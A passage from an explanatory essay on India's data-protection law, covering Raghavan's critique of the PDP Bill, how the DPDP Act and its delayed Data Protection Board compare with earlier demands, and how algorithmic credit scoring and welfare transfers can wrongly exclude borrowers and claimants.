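Raghavan thought the exemptions for government agencies risked creating a "two-speed" law, with one standard for companies and another for the state. Six members of the joint committee dissented over the clause containing these exemptions, but the committee did not recommend limiting it. When the government withdrew the bill, she could not tell whether it had accepted these concerns or was avoiding them.

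Finally, Raghavan argued that additions to the bill over four years had led it away from its original purpose of protecting privacy. These included proposals on non-personal data, a testing scheme for new technology, rules for hardware manufacturers and an Indian alternative to SWIFT, the network banks use to send international payment instructions.

Her evidence about the government's motives is indirect, since she inferred them from unresolved disputes and public reactions rather than from private conversations with officials. The law that followed makes her account more plausible. The DPDP Act lets companies send data abroad unless the government specifically restricts it, and it covers only digital personal data. The government gave way on localisation and dropped many of the extra subjects packed into the earlier bill, but kept wide exemptions for itself.

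### How the Act compares with the earlier demands

The published description of Raghavan's 2023 episode of Serious Privacy does not include her opinion of the Act. The table below compares the Act with Dvara's submission and is not her own assessment. The details of the Act come mainly from Roy and Zanfir-Fortuna's explainer.

| What Dvara wanted in 2020 | What the DPDP Act provides |
|---|---|
| Stronger protections for users | Partly. Consent must meet strict conditions, and people can correct and erase data, but they cannot move it to another company |
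| An independent regulator | No. The government appoints the Data Protection Board and makes the detailed rules |
| Narrower exemptions for the state | No. The government can grant exemptions on grounds such as security and public order |
| A general duty of fair and reasonable processing | No. The Act sets out no general principles for processing data |
| Rights that do not depend on harm | Largely. Organisations must report breaches to the Board and to each person affected |
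| Nothing on non-personal data | Yes |
| Clear transitional provisions | Late. The Act left the dates to the government, which set them in November 2025 |

Given Raghavan's argument about consent, the Act's most important omission is a fairness duty. The Act allows data processing only with consent or for one of a list of "legitimate uses". The list omits two grounds that European companies rely on, performing a contract and the company's own legitimate interests, so Indian lenders will have to depend on consent even more heavily.

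The Act does make that consent harder to abuse. A company must ask separately for each new purpose, offer its notice in English or one of India's constitutionally recognised languages, and make consent as easy to withdraw as to give. These rules would help when a request bundles a loan with marketing, but much less when a borrower has to accept a single unfair purpose to get the loan.

A person must also use the company's own grievance process before she can complain to the Board. If the Board finds her complaint false or frivolous, it can fine her up to Rs 10,000, a serious deterrent to someone on a low income. Any fine the company pays goes to the government's general fund, not to her. Many of the people Dvara interviewed in 2017 had asked for an easy route to redress with full compensation.

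The Act contains a version of risk-based supervision, but the government decides which organisations face stricter duties. It can designate an organisation as a "significant data fiduciary" because of the volume or sensitivity of its data, the risk to people's rights, or broader concerns such as national security. That organisation must then appoint a data protection officer based in India, hire an independent auditor and regularly assess the effects of its processing. These preventive duties are sensible, but the Act sets no numerical thresholds, so companies cannot easily predict which of them will be designated. The Board can investigate complaints and impose fines, but it cannot issue guidance or regulations, so it lacks some of the milder tools that a responsive regulator would normally try first.

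The state has fewer duties under the Act than the list of exemptions alone suggests. When a government body relies on a legitimate use instead of consent, it does not have to answer requests to see, correct or erase data, unless later rules say otherwise. A welfare claimant could therefore be refused such a request even if the government never formally exempts the department. Justice Srikrishna has criticised the exemptions too. The government can also exempt classes of private companies, and the Act mentions startups, which could include new lending apps.

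### A regulator without members

The government has been slow to set up the regulator. On 6 May 2026 the information technology ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members, with a 30-day deadline. An official told Hindustan Times that the appointments "had not been finalised" as of 14 November (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026).

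The same day, the ministry announced an online portal for companies that want to become consent managers. Applicants must be Indian companies with a net worth of at least 20 million rupees, and the Board decides whether to register them (Rijo, 2026, *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*). The Board therefore had no one to review the first applications. Verma (2026), in *DPDP Dilemma*, asked on 26 November whether the Board was ready.

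Consent managers extend the idea behind Account Aggregators to the rest of the economy. They must answer to the individual, not to the companies that want her data, which improves on the consent tools most websites use. But people will not be able to use them with companies until May 2027, when the Act's main duties and penalties are due to begin. The government has meanwhile continued to adjust the law by executive order. India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) describes one that clarified the rules on data audits and on consent for children and people with disabilities.

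Appointing five people would fill the Board but would not settle whether it is independent, a question Siddiqui (2026) raised in July in *Is India's Data Protection Board Independent Enough To Protect You?* The Supreme Court could still narrow the state's exemptions in the constitutional challenge it was hearing in October. Unless it does, the Board will begin work in 2027 with the weaknesses Dvara warned about in 2020 and without the fairness duty that the earlier bill would have let it enforce.

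## What does her work say about automated decisions and governing AI?

Raghavan's published work on automated decisions mostly concerns welfare payments and the rules behind them. No known article or speech sets out her view on how India should regulate AI or on algorithmic credit scoring, which uses a statistical or machine-learning model to estimate whether a loan applicant will repay. Her arguments about data are relevant to both, but anyone who applies them to these topics is drawing their own inference.

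### What she has written

The research agenda she ran at Dvara included consumer analytics, so the institute's papers from 2016 to 2020 may contain work on scoring that she did not write. Her 2021 interview and her 2022 history of the PDP Bill do not cover AI. In April 2023 she spoke on the panel *The Ethics of Digitization in India* with a researcher who studies algorithmic transparency.

Raghavan's clearest statement on automated systems came in December 2024, in a blog series she co-edited for the Socio-Legal Studies Association, a British academic body. The series grew out of a European project on private technology firms that become embedded in public services (Lynskey and Gentile, 2024, *Preserving Public Values in The Automated State*). Raghavan wrote one post alone, on the rules that govern automated systems. She and her three co-editors also wrote the closing post, *Looking back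 to look ahead*, which comments briefly on the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires an "appropriate" degree of transparency from high-risk systems, and the editors note the view that this lets providers decide what to disclose, without necessarily explaining how a system works internally.

### How a lender's model reaches a decision

Indian lenders used to rely largely on credit bureau scores, which are based mainly on a person's outstanding loans and repayment history, according to the Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre in Delhi. First-time borrowers have no such history, so digital lenders also use other data. A typical algorithm combines bureau records, bank and investment details from Account Aggregators, and "alternate data" such as shopping habits or the type of phone, according to an article in The New Indian Express.

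The lender trains its model on past loans. In one common method, logistic regression, the software weights each piece of information by how strongly it predicted default among earlier borrowers. It then adds up a new applicant's weighted values and converts the total into a probability of default.

The lender then chooses a cut-off. Suppose it earns Rs 1,000 if the customer repays a loan and loses Rs 6,000 if she defaults. If the probability of default is p, lending is profitable on average only when 1,000 × (1 − p) exceeds 6,000 × p, so p must be below one in seven, or about 14 per cent. Not every lender automates the whole decision. IFC's *Cracking the Credit Code*, a study of emerging markets, describes systems ranging from simple rules to hybrids of machine learning and manual work.

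The model can go wrong because the data are wrong, for example when a credit bureau puts someone else's debt on an applicant's record. It can also give a wrong result from accurate data, if a pattern that signals risk in most applicants is harmless in others. And its repayment data cover only people the lender approved. A lender that has rarely lent to migrant workers has few examples of migrants repaying, and it gets no new ones from those it rejects.

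Removing gender or caste from the inputs does not solve this, because location or phone type can act as a substitute. Analysts told Context, a news site, that loan apps' algorithms disproportionately exclude women and other marginalised groups among first-time borrowers. Scoring was supposed to reduce the role of loan officers' personal judgment, but it may do that and still repeat the pattern of their past decisions.

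### An illustration: a wrongly rejected applicant

Suppose Meena, an invented applicant, comes from a village in Odisha and sews garments in Surat, Gujarat. Her true chance of default is 8 per cent, well below the cut-off. But the lender's file contains an unpaid loan that belongs to another woman with the same name. The model also rates Meena as riskier because she is applying from Gujarat with a SIM card registered in Odisha. Together these raise the model's estimate to 18 per cent, and the app rejects her.

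Suppose too that this happens after 13 May 2027, when the main rights in the DPDP Act are due to apply.

| What Meena wants | What the Act and its 2025 rules give her |
|---|---|
| To see her data | A summary of the data and what the lender does with them, and the names of the organisations it shared them with |
| To remove the other woman's loan | A right to have inaccurate or misleading data corrected |
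| To complain | A complaint to the lender, which has up to 90 days to respond, and then to the Data Protection Board |
| To know why the model rejected her | No right to an explanation |
| To have a person reconsider | No right to human review |

The applicant has a good case about the false loan. The Act also requires a lender to keep her data complete and accurate if it is likely to use them to make a decision that affects her. But the lender does not have to run her application again after the file is corrected.

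The SIM card is a harder problem because the record is accurate. Meena could argue that the score is itself personal data and that it is "misleading", but the Board has not yet had the chance to rule on this. She may never learn that the SIM card counted against her. In *Automated Decision-Making in Indian Credit Scoring*, Sejwal and Gupta (2026) similarly argue that a right to correct data does little when nobody can see how the model works, and they call for a right to explanation. Under a general duty of fair and reasonable processing, which Dvara Research asked for in 2020, Meena could also have argued that it is unfair to treat moving for work as a sign of default.

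The rules do mention algorithms. An organisation that the government designates as a "significant data fiduciary" must check that its algorithmic software is unlikely to endanger people's rights. That might lead a large lender to find the SIM problem, but it gives Meena nothing to demand. The government can also exempt startups from both the access right and the duty of accuracy. (A bank may separately owe her reasons under the Reserve Bank's lending rules, which this example leaves out.)

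The World Bank recommends that lenders explain the basis of algorithmic decisions and that consumers be able to request human intervention. In *Informational Privacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Tandon and Gupta (2025) want the DPDP Act to require human review of critical decisions. Either change would help Meena, provided the reviewer had the time to check the model's decision and the authority to change it.

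Borrowers would also have to be willing to complain. For *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability* (2022), Ramesh, Kameswaran and colleagues interviewed 29 financially stressed users of instant loan apps in India. Many felt indebted to the apps for lending to them at all. They accepted harsh terms, shared more data than they needed to, and blamed themselves when things went badly. People in that position are unlikely to use a complaints procedure, however well lawmakers design it. This supports Raghavan's general preference for duties that bind companies even if customers don't act.

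### Does more data help poor borrowers?

The detail about Meena's SIM card comes from a Center for Financial Inclusion study of how digital lenders treat India's more than 54 million interstate migrants. The study, based on desk research and industry interviews, found that most digital lenders focused on young, employed city dwellers, whose regular incomes leave plenty of data. Migrants often change phone numbers between home and work, which can stop them from passing identity checks. Many ask a shopkeeper to make digital payments for them, so the transactions may not appear under their names. Of 30 popular loan apps the centre examined, 28 worked only in English.

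The centre did not test how many good borrowers the models reject, and its main case, a factory worker called Mohan, is a composite. But it identifies plausible ways for a model to fail people who would repay. Its proposed remedy is also awkward for anyone who wants to limit data use, because the centre suggests that lenders learn more about migrants. It points to a planned scoring model that would use migrants' travel, remittances, phone top-ups and GPS location.

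There is some evidence that such data can help lenders assess borrowers. In *Financial Inclusion and Alternate Credit Scoring*, Alok, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) used records from a large Indian fintech lender and found that a borrower's apps, social connections and call logs could substitute for a bureau score. Their simulations suggested that lenders could use this information to lend to people who had no score.

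In a 2026 working paper, Sumit Agarwal and six colleagues examine what happened after Google barred Android loan apps in 2019 from reading contacts, call logs and text-message metadata. Lenders had used these data to judge applicants and to press borrowers for repayment. Using more than 200,000 applications made to one large lender between 2017 and 2022, the researchers compared Android users with iPhone users, whom the change did not affect.

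According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Privacy Comes at a Cost for Fintech Borrowers*, a summary from one researcher's university, applications from Android users rose by about 26 per cent, with no significant change among iPhone users. The approval rate fell by 16 to 18 percentage points. Defaults on approved loans barely changed because the lender had become more selective, and its profits fell by 20 to 23 per cent. Young people, people on lower incomes, first-time borrowers and members of historically marginalised communities were the most likely to lose out. The researchers estimate that a first fintech loan raises the chance of getting any formal credit over the next four years by 13.7 percentage points, so missing out on one could affect these borrowers for years.

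The number of loans need not have fallen as steeply as the approval rate, because more people applied. If the lender had approved half of 100 applications before the change, it would have made 50 loans. Afterwards, with 126 applications and a rate 17 points lower, it would have made about 42. (The starting rate of one half is invented.)

Even so, the researchers estimate that borrowers as a group gained slightly. They calculate that borrowers valued the extra privacy at 20.8 to 36.3 per cent of a month's income, and that consumer welfare rose by 0.23 to 0.60 per cent after subtracting the cost of lost credit.

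Google's ban closely resembles the access controls "independent of consent" that Raghavan and Singh had called for, since no borrower could waive it by tapping "agree". The study supports her position, because borrowers responded as though they valued the protection. It also shows a drawback. Borrowers gained slightly on average, but some first-time borrowers, the people she is most concerned about, could no longer get a loan.

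The findings come from one lender, and iPhone owners in India are an unusual comparison group. The ban also removed both a source of information and a means of intimidation, so the fall in approvals does not show how much of the lost lending depended on lenders being able to call borrowers' relatives. A regulator could reasonably forbid those calls and still let lenders use less intrusive information to assess risk. Bank records from Account Aggregators are one option, although they would help least with borrowers paid in cash. Lenders did not have this option for most of the study period because the Aggregator network did not yet exist.

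### Her research on welfare payments

Raghavan's doctoral research concerns India's direct benefit transfers, a system in which people cannot switch to another provider. According to Tirthani's *The Trilemma of Direct Benefit Transfers and Welfare Fiscal Policies*, the transfers cover 310 central government schemes across 54 ministries and have paid out more than Rs 50 trillion (about $520 billion) since they began.

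She had worked on these payments before her doctorate. *An operational architecture for privacy-by-design in public service applications* (2020), which she wrote with Anubhutie Singh and three computer scientists, describes how a transfer works. A ministry official creates and signs a file listing each recipient's Aadhaar number, the scheme and the amount, then sends it to a central platform, the Public Financial Management System. The National Payments Corporation of India then uses the Aadhaar numbers to route the money to people's bank accounts. The paper proposes encrypting the data along the whole route, with different regulators controlling access at different stages.

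This can exclude people even though it doesn't require machine learning. If a claimant's Aadhaar number is linked to an old account or is missing from the list, the money does not reach her, and the official at her local office may be unable to say why.

In her 2024 post, *The role of soft law in the digital state*, Raghavan asks who is responsible when "the computer says no". She starts with soft law, the circulars, manuals and FAQs that officials write to guide other officials. The direct benefit transfer system has no overarching statute. Bodies such as the Prime Minister's Office created it through executive instructions, and similar documents still govern it. These documents contain much of what claimants need to know, including how the system makes decisions and how to complain, but they bind only the bureaucracy, so claimants have little chance of enforcing them in court if officials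 ignore them.

Raghavan goes further, arguing that software can change the law in practice. Officials revise their documents to keep up with technical updates, and courts sometimes rely on those documents to interpret the law. In a hypothetical case, an update starts rejecting claimants whose names are spelled differently in two databases, so the ministry amends its manual to tell them to correct their Aadhaar records first. Claimants now face a new condition that began as a decision about matching names, even though Parliament has not changed the law.

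She accepts that soft law is needed because these systems change too often for a statute to describe in detail. Her foreign examples also show that legislation is not enough. Britain's Universal Credit, a benefit that people normally claim online, rests on social security law that barely covers its digital design. The Netherlands had secondary legislation for SyRI, a system that scored welfare recipients on how likely they were to commit fraud, but a court found that legal basis unsatisfactory and the government stopped using the system. The post calls for closer study of how these documents evolve but does not propose a remedy. A modest remedy would be to put the right to reasons and the right to appeal in a statute and leave the technical details to manuals.

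### How this compares with India's AI policy

India has no comprehensive AI law. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2026), a research group, says the government largely favours self-regulation. The information technology ministry's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 adopted seven principles from a Reserve Bank committee's August report on AI in finance. The principles include fairness, accountability and making systems understandable. Malhotra (2025), in *What It Will Take for India’s New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*, credits the guidelines for committing to trust and inclusion.

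Raghavan's post on soft law predates both documents, but her argument applies to them. A rejected applicant like Meena cannot sue a lender for breaching a guideline. The Reserve Bank is better placed than the ministry to fix this in finance, because it can turn its committee's recommendations into binding directions for lenders. According to the Center for Financial Inclusion, an earlier Reserve Bank working group on digital lending recommended that lenders keep verifiable audit trails for their algorithms.

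Another of the seven principles is that responsible innovation should take priority over cautionary restraint, other things being equal. Raghavan had warned in 2022 about the return of arguments that set privacy against innovation. The principle is milder than those arguments, but it does mean that officials should favour innovation when they are unsure.

The Reserve Bank is also concerned about different harms. In October 2025 its deputy governor, Swaminathan J, warned that unmanaged risks from algorithmic decisions could spread from one institution to the whole financial system (Panda 2025, *Algorithmic decisions pose systemic risks*). A model that wrongly rejects migrants may not pose this danger and could be profitable and stable for years, so a regulator looking mainly for systemic risk might never examine it.

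Supporters of DEPA, the consent-based design behind Account Aggregators, want to extend it to training AI models. Raghavan complained that the rules for aggregators did little to restrict what firms did with data once they had it. Training makes that problem harder, because a borrower who withdraws her consent cannot easily remove what a model has already learned from her records.

The government may move towards firmer rules. On 11 June 2026 the information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, indicated that it might change its earlier stance on governing AI, according to Nadkarni (2026). If that leads to a statute, Universal Credit and SyRI are reasons to look closely at how much it leaves to the manuals.
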